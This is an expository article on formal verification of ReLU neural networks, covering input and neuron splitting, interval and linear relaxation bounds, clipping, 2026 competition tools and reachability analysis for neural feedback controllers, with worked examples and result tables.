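Everett and colleagues tested this on a random ReLU network with two inputs, 50 hidden neurons and two outputs. Each method had two seconds to enclose the outputs in a convex shape, using CROWN, which gives tighter bounds than interval propagation. The greedy version used 280 boxes, and its shape had 1.8 percent more area than the smallest convex shape containing the true outputs. This error was at least 79 percent lower than the error from the original order with the same bounds. On the robot arm with interval bounds, changing only the order cut the error by 80 percent.

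The 280 boxes can't be compared directly with the 397 for the robot arm, because the network, the bounds, the target shape and the stopping rule were all different.

A further variant starts from an input whose output is near the middle of the sampled range. It grows a box around that input while the computed outputs stay inside the sampled range, then divides only the rest of the input region. This variant used 275 boxes, hardly an improvement on 280. Everett and colleagues worked out how to divide the remaining region only for networks with two inputs.

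The greedy order isn't always better. In another test, each method could bound at most 100 boxes. With CROWN, on networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the error in the enclosing output box averaged 0.053 with the greedy order and 0.012 with the original order. On much deeper networks, the greedy order gave a smaller error, 0.118 compared with 0.203.

Greedy splitting can also focus on whichever bound an application needs. In the collision-avoidance example, the controller uses only lower bounds on its scores, and greedy splitting tightened those bounds enough for a vehicle to reach its goal in 7 seconds instead of 9.

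The printed pseudocode for both the simulation-guided and the greedy algorithm removes a box from the list before checking whether to stop. If the program then stops, the result leaves out that box's outputs, so the enclosure may not be sound. In the greedy algorithm, the omitted box is the one that sticks out furthest. The program has to put the box back before it stops.

### Which side to cut

After choosing a box to split, a scheme must also choose which input's range to halve. One guide is the smear value described earlier, and ReluVal halves the range of the input with the largest one. To compute the smear values, ReluVal works backwards from the output, starting with bounds on the derivative of each ReLU. The derivative is 1 if the neuron is active throughout the box, 0 if it is inactive throughout, and bounded by the interval [0, 1] if it could be either. Combining these bounds with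 the weights, layer by layer, gives bounds on how fast the output can change with each input.

Wang and colleagues compared this rule with cutting the inputs in a fixed order on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. The rule reduced the average number of successive cuts by 10.85 percent and the running time by up to 96 percent. The time can fall much more than the number of cuts because removing one level of cuts from the whole search halves the number of boxes. Their formula uses the largest absolute value in the derivative's interval, but their pseudocode uses the interval's upper end. An input whose derivative lies between −10 and −9 would come last under the pseudocode, although it may have the most influence. This can slow the search but can't make the result unsound.

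ReluVal can also use the derivative bounds to avoid splitting an input. If the interval for an input's derivative doesn't include zero, the output always rises or always falls with that input, so its extremes lie at the two ends of the input's range. ReluVal then checks only those two values. In ReluVal's tests, this reduced the running time by only about 17 percent.

*Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) argues against using gradients to choose which input to split. Its method bounds the network with linear programs, which are exact for neurons that are active throughout the box or inactive throughout it. All the looseness comes from undecided neurons, which could be either. An input with a large gradient strongly affects the output, but splitting that input may not settle any of these neurons.

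A shadow price is the rate at which the best value of a linear program changes as one of its constraints moves. Here, each neuron's bounds are the best values of linear programs whose constraints include the sides of the input box. Standard solvers compute shadow prices along with the solution, so the method can estimate how much each possible cut would tighten every neuron's bounds without trying the cuts. For each cut, it multiplies every undecided neuron's estimated upper bound by the size of its estimated lower bound and adds up the products. The total is zero when no neurons are undecided, and the method chooses the cut with the smallest total.

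Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared the two rules on ACAS Xu, using the same linear programs to bound each box. The table shows the total number of boxes, including those later split, for some of the properties.

| Property | Networks | Gradient rule | Shadow prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5,241 | 4,541 |
| 3 | 42 | 464 | 164 |
| 6 | 1 | over 1,808 (timed out) | 1,210 |
| 8 | 1 | 95 | 245 |
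| 9 | 1 | 947 | 737 |

Shadow prices were faster on eight of the ten properties. They were slower on property 8, and both rules timed out on property 7. The gain was usually modest and was clearest on property 3, where verification took 64 percent less time. Everett points out that the method determines only which side of a box to cut, not which box to work on when the aim is a tight range.

### When adaptive splitting helps

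The error theorem shows where small boxes are necessary. Suppose a network has one output with an upper limit, and let m(x) be the distance from the output at x up to that limit. The computed interval for a box of width h is at most γh wide and contains the true output at every x in the box, so its upper end is at most γh above any of those outputs. If γh is less than m(x) for even one x in the box, the whole box is safe.

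Now suppose each split halves all n sides of a box. A final box of width h came from a box of width 2h that the bounds couldn't prove safe, so 2γh must be at least m(x) for every x in it. This means that h is at least m(x)/2γ. Adding up the boxes gives

N ≤ ∫ (2γ/m(x))^n dx

unless the first box was already safe. A uniform grid has to use the smallest value of m everywhere, while an adaptive scheme pays for small boxes only where m is small. Its cost therefore depends on the volume of inputs whose outputs lie near the limit.

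A small change to the example network shows how large the difference can be. Let

F(x) = (1/n) Σ [ReLU(x_i + 1) − 2 ReLU(x_i)]

on the unit box. The output is 1 minus the average of the inputs, so it comes close to 1 only near the corner where all the inputs are zero. Suppose outputs above 1.01 are unsafe. On a cube of side h, the computed upper bound is h above the true maximum. At that corner the cubes can be at most 0.01 wide, so a uniform grid needs 100 segments per input. An adaptive scheme that halves all the sides at once can use much larger cubes elsewhere:

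| Inputs | Uniform grid | Adaptive scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 52 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 14,478 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 213 million |

With ten inputs and a microsecond per box, the adaptive scheme takes about three and a half minutes, while the uniform grid takes 3 million years. But the number of adaptive boxes still grows rapidly with the number of inputs, even though this case is very favourable because the output approaches the limit at a single corner.

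### The theory of certified optimisation

A similar integral appears in work on finding the maximum of an unknown function. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, consider a function f that an algorithm can evaluate only at chosen points. The algorithm also knows a Lipschitz constant L, which means that f never changes by more than L per unit of distance. It has to find a point where f is within ε of its maximum and prove that no other point is better by more than ε. With n inputs, they show that the number of evaluations the best algorithm needs is nearly proportional to

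∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)^n

If f(x) is well below the maximum, f must stay below it for some distance around x. So one evaluation there rules out a large region, while an evaluation where f(x) is close to the maximum rules out only a small one.

They prove the upper bound using an algorithm much like Moore-Skelboe. The algorithm evaluates f at the centre of each cell, adds the most f could rise within the cell, and splits the cell with the highest total. Hansen and colleagues had proved a similar upper bound for one input in 1991 and wrote that extending it to several inputs appeared difficult.

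The lower bound applies to every algorithm that provides a proof, even one designed with full knowledge of f. If the algorithm evaluates f at too few points, some region near the maximum contains none of them. Another function could agree with f at every evaluated point, change no faster than L, and have a bump in that region. The algorithm can't rule out that function, so its proof is invalid.

Working out the integral for three shapes shows how much the cost depends on f:

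| Shape of f | Evaluations as ε shrinks | Making ε ten times smaller with five inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One sharp peak with straight sides | grow like log(1/ε) | adds a fixed number |
| One rounded peak | grow like ε^(−n/2) | multiplies them by about 316 |
| Constant | grow like ε^(−n) | multiplies them by 100,000 |

A ReLU network whose output has a single highest point has a sharp peak there, because the network is piecewise linear. But a ReLU network can also be constant over a large region. For a constant function, as Bachoc and colleagues explain, any point is a maximum, so a single evaluation finds one, but proving that it is a maximum takes about (L/ε)^n evaluations, essentially a full grid.

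The theorem is more precise about the effect of accuracy than about the effect of the number of inputs, n. Its upper and lower bounds contain constants raised to the power n, so the gap between them grows exponentially with n. The lower bound also doesn't apply directly to neural network verifiers, because they have access to the weights. An interval method uses them, but with its bounds, γ takes the place of L, and γ can be large even when the network's output is constant.

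### When every box is equally loose

The original example network, which always outputs 1, is the worst case for adaptive splitting. Suppose outputs above 1.1 are unsafe. The upper bound for a box is 1 plus the average length of its sides, wherever the box is, so every final box must have an average side length of at most 0.1. Such a box has a volume of at most 0.1^n, so it takes at least 10^n of them to fill the unit box. A uniform grid with 10 segments per input uses exactly 10^n boxes, so no other arrangement can use fewer with interval bounds.

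In practice, the specification-guided scheme does slightly worse than the uniform grid, because halving gives sides of 1/8 and then 1/16, but never 1/10. It always halves the longest side, so with five inputs it has to cut two sides to 1/16 and the other three to 1/8. That makes 131,072 final boxes, against 100,000 for the uniform grid. It computes bounds for 262,143 boxes in total, including those it split along the way.

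The simulation-guided scheme fails too. Every sample gives an output of 1, so the sampled range is a single point, and the output range computed for every box extends beyond it. The scheme therefore splits every box down to width ε. The greedy order doesn't help, because the computed ranges for boxes of the same size all extend equally far, and the outer range stays the same until the last of those boxes is split.

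A network that isn't constant also behaves this way if the bounds on its outputs are too loose over most of the input region. In the nine-pixel test on handwritten digits, the specification-guided scheme apparently saved nothing over a uniform grid with two segments per input.

### Tests with more than two inputs

All three comparisons with a uniform grid in the table of box counts used networks with two inputs. Everett and colleagues also tested networks with four inputs, but without a uniform grid for comparison. The table below shows the average error in the lower bounds for ten random networks with 100 hidden neurons, using interval bounds and at most 100 boxes.

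| Method | Two inputs | Four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 1.50 | 31.1 |
| Simulation-guided | 0.247 | 14.0 |
| Greedy | 0.170 | 13.3 |

Greedy splitting reduced the error by a factor of almost 9 with two inputs but only 2.3 with four, where the order of splitting made little difference. The networks with four inputs also had ten outputs instead of two, so the smaller reduction may not be due to the number of inputs alone. Everett and colleagues left higher-dimensional inputs to future work.

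The five-input ACAS Xu results are more encouraging. The box counts from Rubies-Royo and colleagues appear to be totals over all the networks tested, since property 4 took only 84 boxes for 42 networks. If so, property 1 took about 100 boxes per network with shadow prices, of which about 51 were final boxes. A uniform grid with three segments per input has 243 boxes. But their method uses linear programs, which give much tighter bounds than interval propagation and take longer to solve, so these results don't show that adaptive splitting would do as well with plain intervals.

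A follow-up to ReluVal, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), reports that halving input ranges becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows. ReluVal's results on handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, fit this. It proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when every pixel could change by up to 1, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and 721 when the limit was 2. The proportion fell quickly towards zero at higher limits. Cutting every pixel's range even once would create too many boxes to check, so these proofs must have relied mainly on bounds that were already tight before any splitting.

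More recently, *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) found similar results when checking networks meant to certify that a controlled system stays safe. In an example with three state variables, one stage of the method divided the region into 125 parts and took 9.5 seconds. In a separate test, the running time grew exponentially with the number of inputs. This doesn't isolate the effect of box splitting, though, because the paper estimates the amount of computation as N^d for N neurons and d inputs, so the size of the network also matters.

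*BernBRS* can either cut an input or restrict some neurons, and for each piece it estimates which would tighten the bounds more. It processes the pieces in batches, starting with those of largest estimated volume, and stops when it reaches a preset budget. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* reports that many verifiers for image classifiers now split on neurons instead of inputs.

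## Do tighter bounds or splitting on neurons remove the problem?

Tighter bounds and splitting on neurons each remove the problem for some networks, but not all. If no neuron switches between active and inactive in the input region, tighter bounds can replace millions of boxes with one. If some neurons do switch, we still need small boxes where that happens, and the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With splitting on neurons, the amount of computation depends on how many neurons could be either active or inactive, and it can grow exponentially with that number.

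### Bounding a ReLU with straight lines

Interval propagation keeps two numbers for each neuron and discards how the neuron depends on the input. Linear relaxation keeps two linear functions instead, one that never exceeds the neuron's output and one that never falls below it. For a ReLU whose value before activation, z, lies between l and u, there are three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
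- If l ≥ 0, the output is exactly z.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is undecided, and αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for any α between 0 and 1.

In the undecided case, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and forms a triangle with the lower lines 0 and z. The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where its height is −lu/(u − l). For a given width u − l, this height is greatest, at (u − l)/4, when zero is the midpoint of the range.

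*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) gives the same three cases but misprints the denominator as u + l. Code that copied this formula would be unsound. With l = −3 and u = 1, the "upper" line would be −2 at z = 1, below the ReLU's output of 1.

Methods differ mainly in their choice of α. Fast-Lin makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, so the gap between them is the same everywhere and never more than (u − l)/4. CROWN, also from 2018, sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts α for each neuron by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as possible.

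To find an upper limit on an output, these methods work backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. The result is a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. This leaves a linear function a·x + c. Its maximum over a box is its value at the centre plus the sum of each |a_i| times half the width of that side.

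Positive and negative contributions from the same input can cancel in step 3, because the method takes no absolute values until step 4. The extra precision requires more computation, because the method must run the same backward pass for every hidden neuron to get its l and u.

### The example network in one box

In the example network, the values before activation are x_i + 1 and x_i. Neither is negative on the unit box, so no neuron is undecided and the linear bounds on the ReLUs are exact. The x_i terms cancel, so a single box gives the exact output for any number of inputs. Interval bounds needed millions of boxes for five inputs.

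The same thing happens in any box where no neuron changes sign. The bounds on the first layer are exact, so they show whether each neuron in that layer is active or inactive throughout the box. This makes the bounds on the next layer exact, and so on to the output.

When a neuron is undecided, some error remains, but usually much less than with intervals. In the cell worked by hand earlier, y₂ is active and y₁ is undecided, with l = −0.2 and u = 0.5. Replacing y₁ with its upper line gives

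s ≤ 1.43 − 0.86x₁ + 0.86x₂

which is at most 1.77 on the cell. The lower line with α = 1 gives s ≥ x₂ + 1, which is at least 1.4. The true range is 1.4 to 1.7, so the excess width is 0.07, compared with 0.9 for interval bounds. The choice of α matters here, since α = 0 would give a lower bound of only 1.0.

### The error that remains along the creases

A small network shows what linear relaxation can't fix. Let z be the average of the inputs minus 1/2, and let

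F(x) = 2 + ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) − ReLU(z + 1)

On the unit box, the output is always 1, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z and the last neuron is always active. In every cell of side h, z ranges over an interval of width h, so interval bounds give an upper limit of 1 + h, as they do for the example network.

Linear relaxation gives exactly 1 in every cell where z keeps the same sign. Where z ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u, the best upper limit is 1 − lu/(u − l), which can be as high as 1 + h/4. Changing the lower line's slope α can't reduce this limit, because every lower line passes through zero at z = 0, where the upper line equals −lu/(u − l).

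The cells with an error are therefore those that the surface z = 0 passes through. We can bound their number for any neuron in the first layer. We take the input whose weight in that neuron is largest in absolute value, and divide the grid into columns that run along that input. With M segments per input, there are M^(n−1) columns. Across the width of one column, the surface rises or falls by at most (n − 1)h, so it passes through at most n of the column's cells. In total, it passes through at most n·M^(n−1) of the grid's M^n cells.

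In deeper layers the surfaces bend wherever an earlier neuron changes sign, and the computed ranges of z are slightly too wide, so a few neighbouring cells also count as undecided. This changes the constant in the count of undecided cells, but not the power of M. The error in each undecided cell is still proportional to h, so if we split only the cells that need it, the number of boxes grows like (1/τ)^(n−1) as the tolerance τ shrinks, whereas with interval bounds it can grow like (1/τ)^n. With five inputs, making τ ten times smaller then multiplies the number of boxes by about 10,000 instead of 100,000. A uniform grid doesn't get the smaller exponent, because it cuts the cells that no surface crosses as finely as the rest.

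Suppose outputs above 1.01 are unsafe in the three-neuron network. The adaptive scheme here halves every side of a box at once.

| Inputs | Interval bounds, uniform grid | Linear relaxation, splitting where needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 94 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 2.8 million |

Adaptive splitting wouldn't help the interval bounds, since they are equally loose in every cell. The reduction in the number of boxes is very large, but 2.8 million is still a lot for a network with three hidden neurons that always outputs 1.

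The saving also shrinks as inputs are added at a fixed resolution. With 10 segments per input, the surface z = 0 crosses 10 percent of the cells with two inputs, 24 percent with five and 37 percent with ten. A network with hundreds of neurons has hundreds of such surfaces, and on a coarse grid they may together cross almost every cell.

### Two inputs and four inputs in practice

Everett and colleagues tested both linear relaxation and interval bounds on the random networks from the previous section. The table gives the average error in the lower bounds, with splitting limited to 100 bound computations.

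| Bounds | Two inputs, one box | Two inputs, simulation-guided splitting | Four inputs, one box | Four inputs, simulation-guided splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.50 | 0.247 | 31.1 | 14.0 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.278 | 0.0017 | 6.18 | 0.824 |
| CROWN | 0.215 | 0.0013 | 4.51 | 0.560 |

With two inputs, CROWN and splitting together reduce the error from 1.50 to 0.0013, a factor of more than 1,000. With four inputs, they reduce it from 31.1 to 0.56, a factor of 56. CROWN alone cuts the error roughly sevenfold in both cases. The difference comes from splitting, which cuts the remaining error by a factor of 160 with two inputs but only 8 with four.

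That is roughly what we should expect. In a network with many neurons, fewer neurons are undecided over a narrower box, and each of those has a smaller triangle, so the error should fall roughly with the square of the box width. With two inputs, a hundred boxes allow 10 segments per input, which should reduce the error by a factor of about 100. With four inputs, they allow only about 3, which should reduce it by a factor of about 10.

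As with interval bounds, though, some of the gap may come from the extra outputs of the networks with four inputs.

Depth was much less of an obstacle than extra inputs. On networks with two inputs and many hidden layers of 100 neurons, one-box interval bounds had an average error of 169. CROWN with simulation-guided splitting reduced it to 0.00016.

Counting bound computations understates CROWN's running time relative to interval bounds, because each CROWN computation takes longer. But Everett and colleagues also compared running times on a ReLU version of the robot arm, and CROWN with greedy splitting matched the accuracy of interval bounds with simulation-guided splitting in about a fifth of the computation time.

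Every method so far bounds each ReLU separately, and the triangle is the tightest bound of this kind. Bounding several neurons jointly can be tighter. In the three-neuron network, the error arises because bounding the two ReLUs separately loses the fact that ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) always equals z. A joint bound on the pair would include that fact, so one box would be enough for this network.

Joint bounds for every group of neurons take a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz compute them only for a few neurons, chosen with the rules that verifiers normally use to decide which neuron to split. They added this method to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and tested it on handwritten-digit classifiers. The modified verifier solved 49 percent more problems than the original and took 17 percent less time.

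### Splitting on neurons

A verifier can split on an undecided neuron instead of cutting the input box, treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases. The neuron's ReLU is linear in each case, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. If the bounds still don't settle a case, the verifier splits that case on another undecided neuron.

The three-neuron network needs only two cases. If z ≥ 0, −z can't be positive, so ReLU(−z) is zero and the output is exactly 1. If z ≤ 0, ReLU(z) is zero and the output is again exactly 1. These two cases are enough for any number of inputs, while splitting the input box took 2.8 million boxes for five inputs.

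A network with k undecided neurons has up to 2^k combinations of signs to check, or about 10^90 if all 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network were undecided. Verifiers avoid most of these because the bounds often settle a case early and because fixing one neuron can decide others.

How many cases a verifier avoids depends on which neuron it splits first. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the output −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The verifier is looking for outputs of −0.5 or less. If it splits on the sign of 2x₁, the inactive case has x₁ ≤ 0, so x₁ − x₂ is at most 0. Both neurons then output 0, which makes the network's output 0, and the verifier can close that case without splitting on the second neuron.

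If the verifier starts with x₁ − x₂ instead, the inactive case implies only that x₁ ≤ x₂, which leaves the other neuron undecided. The active case does decide it, because x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ ≥ 0 together imply x₁ ≥ 0, although Swisa and Katz write that it doesn't. Their main point still holds, because only the order they recommend closes a case immediately.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose which neuron to split in the ACAS Xu networks. After about two hours of training for each type of problem, the program reduced the average time by 6 to 56 percent compared with Marabou's existing rules. Training it makes sense only if the same network has to pass many related checks.

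Better choices don't guarantee that the number of cases stays small. Suppose we copy the three-neuron, one-input network for each of n inputs and average the copies' outputs. The average is still always 1, but each copy whose sign is open can raise the upper bound by as much as 1/(4n). If outputs above 1.01 are unsafe and there are fewer than 25 inputs, one open sign is enough to push the bound past 1.01. A verifier that splits on neurons must therefore fix all n signs in every case, which takes 2^n cases, or about a million with 20 inputs. Cutting every input's range in half also gives 2^n boxes. Joint bounds on each pair of neurons would again verify this network immediately, but few networks are arranged so neatly.

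### When to split inputs and when to split neurons

For an image classifier, the allowed change to each pixel is usually tiny, so most neurons keep the same sign throughout the box and the verifier can concentrate on the rest. Cutting a single pixel's range does very little. If a first-layer neuron weights all 784 pixels equally, halving one pixel's range narrows the neuron's range by only 0.06 percent, while fixing the neuron's sign removes its error completely.

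A controller with five inputs, each covering a wide range, may start with many undecided neurons. If a first-layer neuron weights all five inputs equally, halving one input's range narrows the neuron's range by 10 percent. The same split also narrows the ranges of the other neurons in that layer and in deeper layers. With so few inputs, the boxes soon become small enough for the bounds to be nearly exact.

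*BernBRS*, which works on networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs, can restrict several neurons in one step. Dividing the range of each of p neurons into three parts would create 3^p cases, but *BernBRS* nests the restrictions so that there are at most 2p + 1. Most of the region should fall into the one case where all p neurons lie in a narrow middle range.

As with boxes, the order of the cases matters mostly when the network is unsafe. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* tests a method that starts with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. On 690 problems with image classifiers, it was up to 80 times faster than existing methods, and the gains were largest when a counterexample existed.

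### Clipping away the part that is already safe

When linear relaxation fails to prove a whole box safe, it often proves part of the box safe. Older verifiers discarded that information and cut the whole box in half. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses it to shrink the box before cutting it.

Suppose the network is safe when its output is at least zero, and the relaxation gives a·x + c as a lower bound on the output. Every input point with a·x + c ≥ 0 is then safe, and only the points with a·x + c < 0 need more work. The method replaces the box with the smallest box that contains those remaining points. For a coordinate with a positive weight a_i, the new upper end is the value at which a·x + c reaches zero when all the other terms are as small as possible. For a negative weight, the same calculation gives a new lower end. This takes a few operations per coordinate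 and doesn't need a solver.

On the unit square, for example, the lower bound x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 proves safety wherever the inputs add up to at least 0.5. The remaining triangle fits in a square of side 0.5, so clipping removes three quarters of the unit square. The bound x₁ + x₂ − 1 proves half of the unit square safe, but clipping removes nothing because the remaining triangle touches all four sides.

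Cutting the square at x₁ = 0.5 before clipping avoids this. In the right half, x₁ is at least 0.5, so any remaining unsafe point has x₂ below 0.5, and clipping removes half of that piece. Zhou and colleagues therefore split a box before clipping it and use the original box's bound for both pieces.

They call this relaxed clipping, because the smallest box usually still contains some inputs that are already safe. Their complete clipping keeps the slanted plane and uses it to tighten the range of each undecided neuron. That would normally require solving a linear program for every neuron, but with one plane it only requires optimizing a single number, which a graphics processor can do for many neurons at once. In their comparison, a round took 0.0028 seconds with this method and 2.47 seconds with a leading commercial solver, even though they stopped the solver after ten iterations.

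Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN and tested it on three competition benchmarks for which the verifier splits inputs. The benchmarks are lsnc (stability of controlled systems), ACAS Xu, and nn4sys (networks for computer systems, such as database indexes). The table shows the total number of subproblems (boxes the verifier had to bound) and the total time.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping after splitting | Complete clipping |
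|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142 million, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of boxes by 96 percent on lsnc, 79 percent on ACAS Xu and 52 percent on nn4sys. The time did not fall nearly as much, because each box took longer. Compared with no clipping, the time fell by only 27 percent on lsnc and rose by 80 percent on nn4sys. Relaxed clipping reduced the time on all three.

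Clipping helped more on problems that couldn't be solved before. Zhou and colleagues tried to verify the stability of a controller for a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN didn't finish within three days. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and in 22 hours with complete clipping. On a version of the problem with a larger region, it finished only with complete clipping, which took 29 hours.

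Linear relaxation, adaptive splitting and clipping together made the 22-hour proof possible, but it still used 1.1 billion boxes. A uniform grid with 32 segments for each of the six inputs has about as many.

Clipping also works when the verifier splits on neurons, because fixing a neuron's sign gives a similar plane. Clipping raised the number of proofs from 121 to 131 on a set of classifiers for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 labels. At most 168 of those problems were provable, so up to 37 provable problems remained unproved.

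### Reusing what earlier splits found

After a split, many verifiers solve each piece from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reuse some of the verifier's earlier results.

Elsaleh and colleagues' method cuts the input box into smaller boxes and splits on neurons within each one. As it splits on neurons, the verifier may find that some combination of signs can't lead to an unsafe output, for example that no unsafe input in the box makes neuron 3 active and neuron 8 inactive. They call such a combination a conflict. A conflict found in a box also holds in every smaller box inside it, because the smaller box contains no new inputs. So if the verifier later cuts the box in half, it can skip that combination in both halves by storing the conflict.

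They tested this on 491 problems from training a stability certificate for a spacecraft-docking controller with four state variables. The verifier had five seconds for its first attempt. If it ran out of time, it halved the widest input range and gave each half 50 percent longer. Reusing conflicts reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, and the verifier solved all 491 problems instead of 489.

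The verifier achieved this speed-up while recording only about eight conflicts per problem and using them fewer than two times, on average. One conflict can rule out a whole branch of the search, which may explain why so few were enough. The method didn't help with another 189 problems from the same training run, which the verifier solved without cutting the input box.

Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, look for such facts before the search begins. Their method fixes each undecided neuron as active and then as inactive, and runs a quick bound calculation each time. If one state is impossible, the neuron must be in the other throughout the search. If fixing one neuron determines the state of another, the method records the link. In the three-neuron network, it would find that when ReLU(z) is active, ReLU(−z) is not. Adding the method to Marabou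 and α,β-CROWN increased the number of safety proofs by up to 34 percent.

### The leading tools in 2026

Clip-and-Verify is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition in 2025 and, as Ladner and colleagues report, again in 2026. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and several of them still split inputs:

| Tool | Place | How it bounds and splits |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Linear relaxation; splits neurons, or inputs on benchmarks such as ACAS Xu |
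| PyRAT | 3 | Zonotopes; splits inputs on small problems and neurons on large ReLU networks |
| CORA | 6 | Zonotopes; splits inputs and neurons at the same time |
| SuperSimple | 9 | Linear relaxation; no splitting |
| Agate | 13 | Interval bounds; splits inputs |

A zonotope is a stretched and slanted box, so like linear relaxation it captures how neurons depend on the same inputs. The runner-up was vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created over two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It combines most of these techniques, including zonotopes and a search for the best α, with a splitting program that runs on graphics processors.

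Agate is the closest of these tools to the original grid method. It came last, but its rank is weak evidence about interval bounds because the tool was an early version, a late bug made its counterexamples invalid, and it scored nothing on the benchmarks it didn't enter. SuperSimple entered every benchmark and came ninth. It runs a short search for counterexamples, then applies CROWN and α-CROWN to the whole input region, so many competition problems evidently need no splitting.

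ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, is now fairly easy to verify. When researchers first studied its ten properties, some checks took days and some never finished. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, relaxed clipping proved 139 cases in about a second each. It used about 18,000 boxes per proof, roughly as many as a uniform grid with seven segments per input, though with much tighter bounds.

Large image classifiers remain hard to verify, even when they are trained to make verification easier. For a new benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six such classifiers and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 5 percent of the images overall, and on 14 percent for the worst network.

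Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, shows that neuron splitting depends on how a network is written. It rewrites an existing network so that neurons that used to keep the same sign become undecided. The new network computes the same function but is harder for verifiers to check.

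## What happens when the network runs in a feedback loop?

In a feedback loop, the bounds for one step become the input set for the next, so small errors can grow at every step. Splitting the input set into cells can limit this growth if the system has few state variables. Control is therefore one of the areas where grids remain practical. A pendulum has two state variables, a simple model of a car has four, and a drone has six to twelve. The set of possible starting states can be large, which leaves many neurons undecided and makes linear relaxation loose, but with so few variables we can still split it.

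### The task

Let x_t be the state of a machine at step t. The network reads the state and chooses an action u_t = F(x_t), and the machine moves to x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where f describes its physics. Engineers call the physical part the plant. If R₀ is the set of starting states, the later reachable sets are

R_{t+1} = {f(x, F(x)) : x in R_t}

The task is to enclose each of R₁ through R_T. The system is safe for T steps if neither R₀ nor any of these enclosures overlaps the unsafe region. Some specifications also require the system to reach a goal, which we can prove by showing that one of the enclosures lies entirely inside the goal.

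Xiang and Johnson model a machine that moves continuously while its controller reads the state at fixed times and holds each action until the next reading. Their method alternates between bounding the network's output and bounding the machine's motion.

A small example shows how errors build up when we bound the two separately. Let the plant be x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t, with the controller

F(x) = 0.5 ReLU(−x) − 0.5 ReLU(x)

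This controller always outputs −0.5x, so the state halves at every step. If it starts between −1 and 1, after five steps it is between −0.031 and 0.031. Interval bound propagation gives the exact range of u, but then we add u to x as if the two were unrelated. If x lies between −r and r, then u lies between −0.5r and 0.5r, and the computed next state lies between −1.5r and 1.5r, so the bounds grow at every step even though the state is shrinking toward zero. After five steps the computed range is −7.6 to 7.6, which is 243 times as wide as the true range.

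### Three ways to keep track of the cells

Suppose we split the starting set into N cells. There are three simple ways to continue after the first step:

1. Merge: enclose all the results in one box, and cut that box into N new cells at each step. This takes T × N cell computations.
2. Follow: track each starting cell separately for all T steps, without splitting it again. This also takes T × N.
3. Re-split: cut every resulting box into N new cells at every step, and never merge them. The last step alone takes N^T.

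The table applies these to the small example with ten cells and five steps.

| Method | Cell computations | Computed range after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 5 | −7.6 to 7.6 |
| Merge | 50 | −0.078 to 0.078 |
| Follow | 50 | −0.79 to 0.79 |
| Re-split | 111,110 | −0.040 to 0.040 |
| True range | | −0.031 to 0.031 |

Re-splitting gives the tightest range here, but it takes 111,110 computations. With the same number, both other methods would give tighter ranges, about ±0.0313 for merging and about ±0.0316 for following.

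Merging works well in this example because each new grid is finer than the last. With N cells per step, a range of ±r becomes ±(0.5 + 1/N)r. The range grows by half at each step with one cell, stays constant with two, and shrinks with three or more. We can therefore follow the system for any number of steps with only three cells per step. If we instead follow the starting cells separately, each cell's box grows by half at every step, however many cells we started with.

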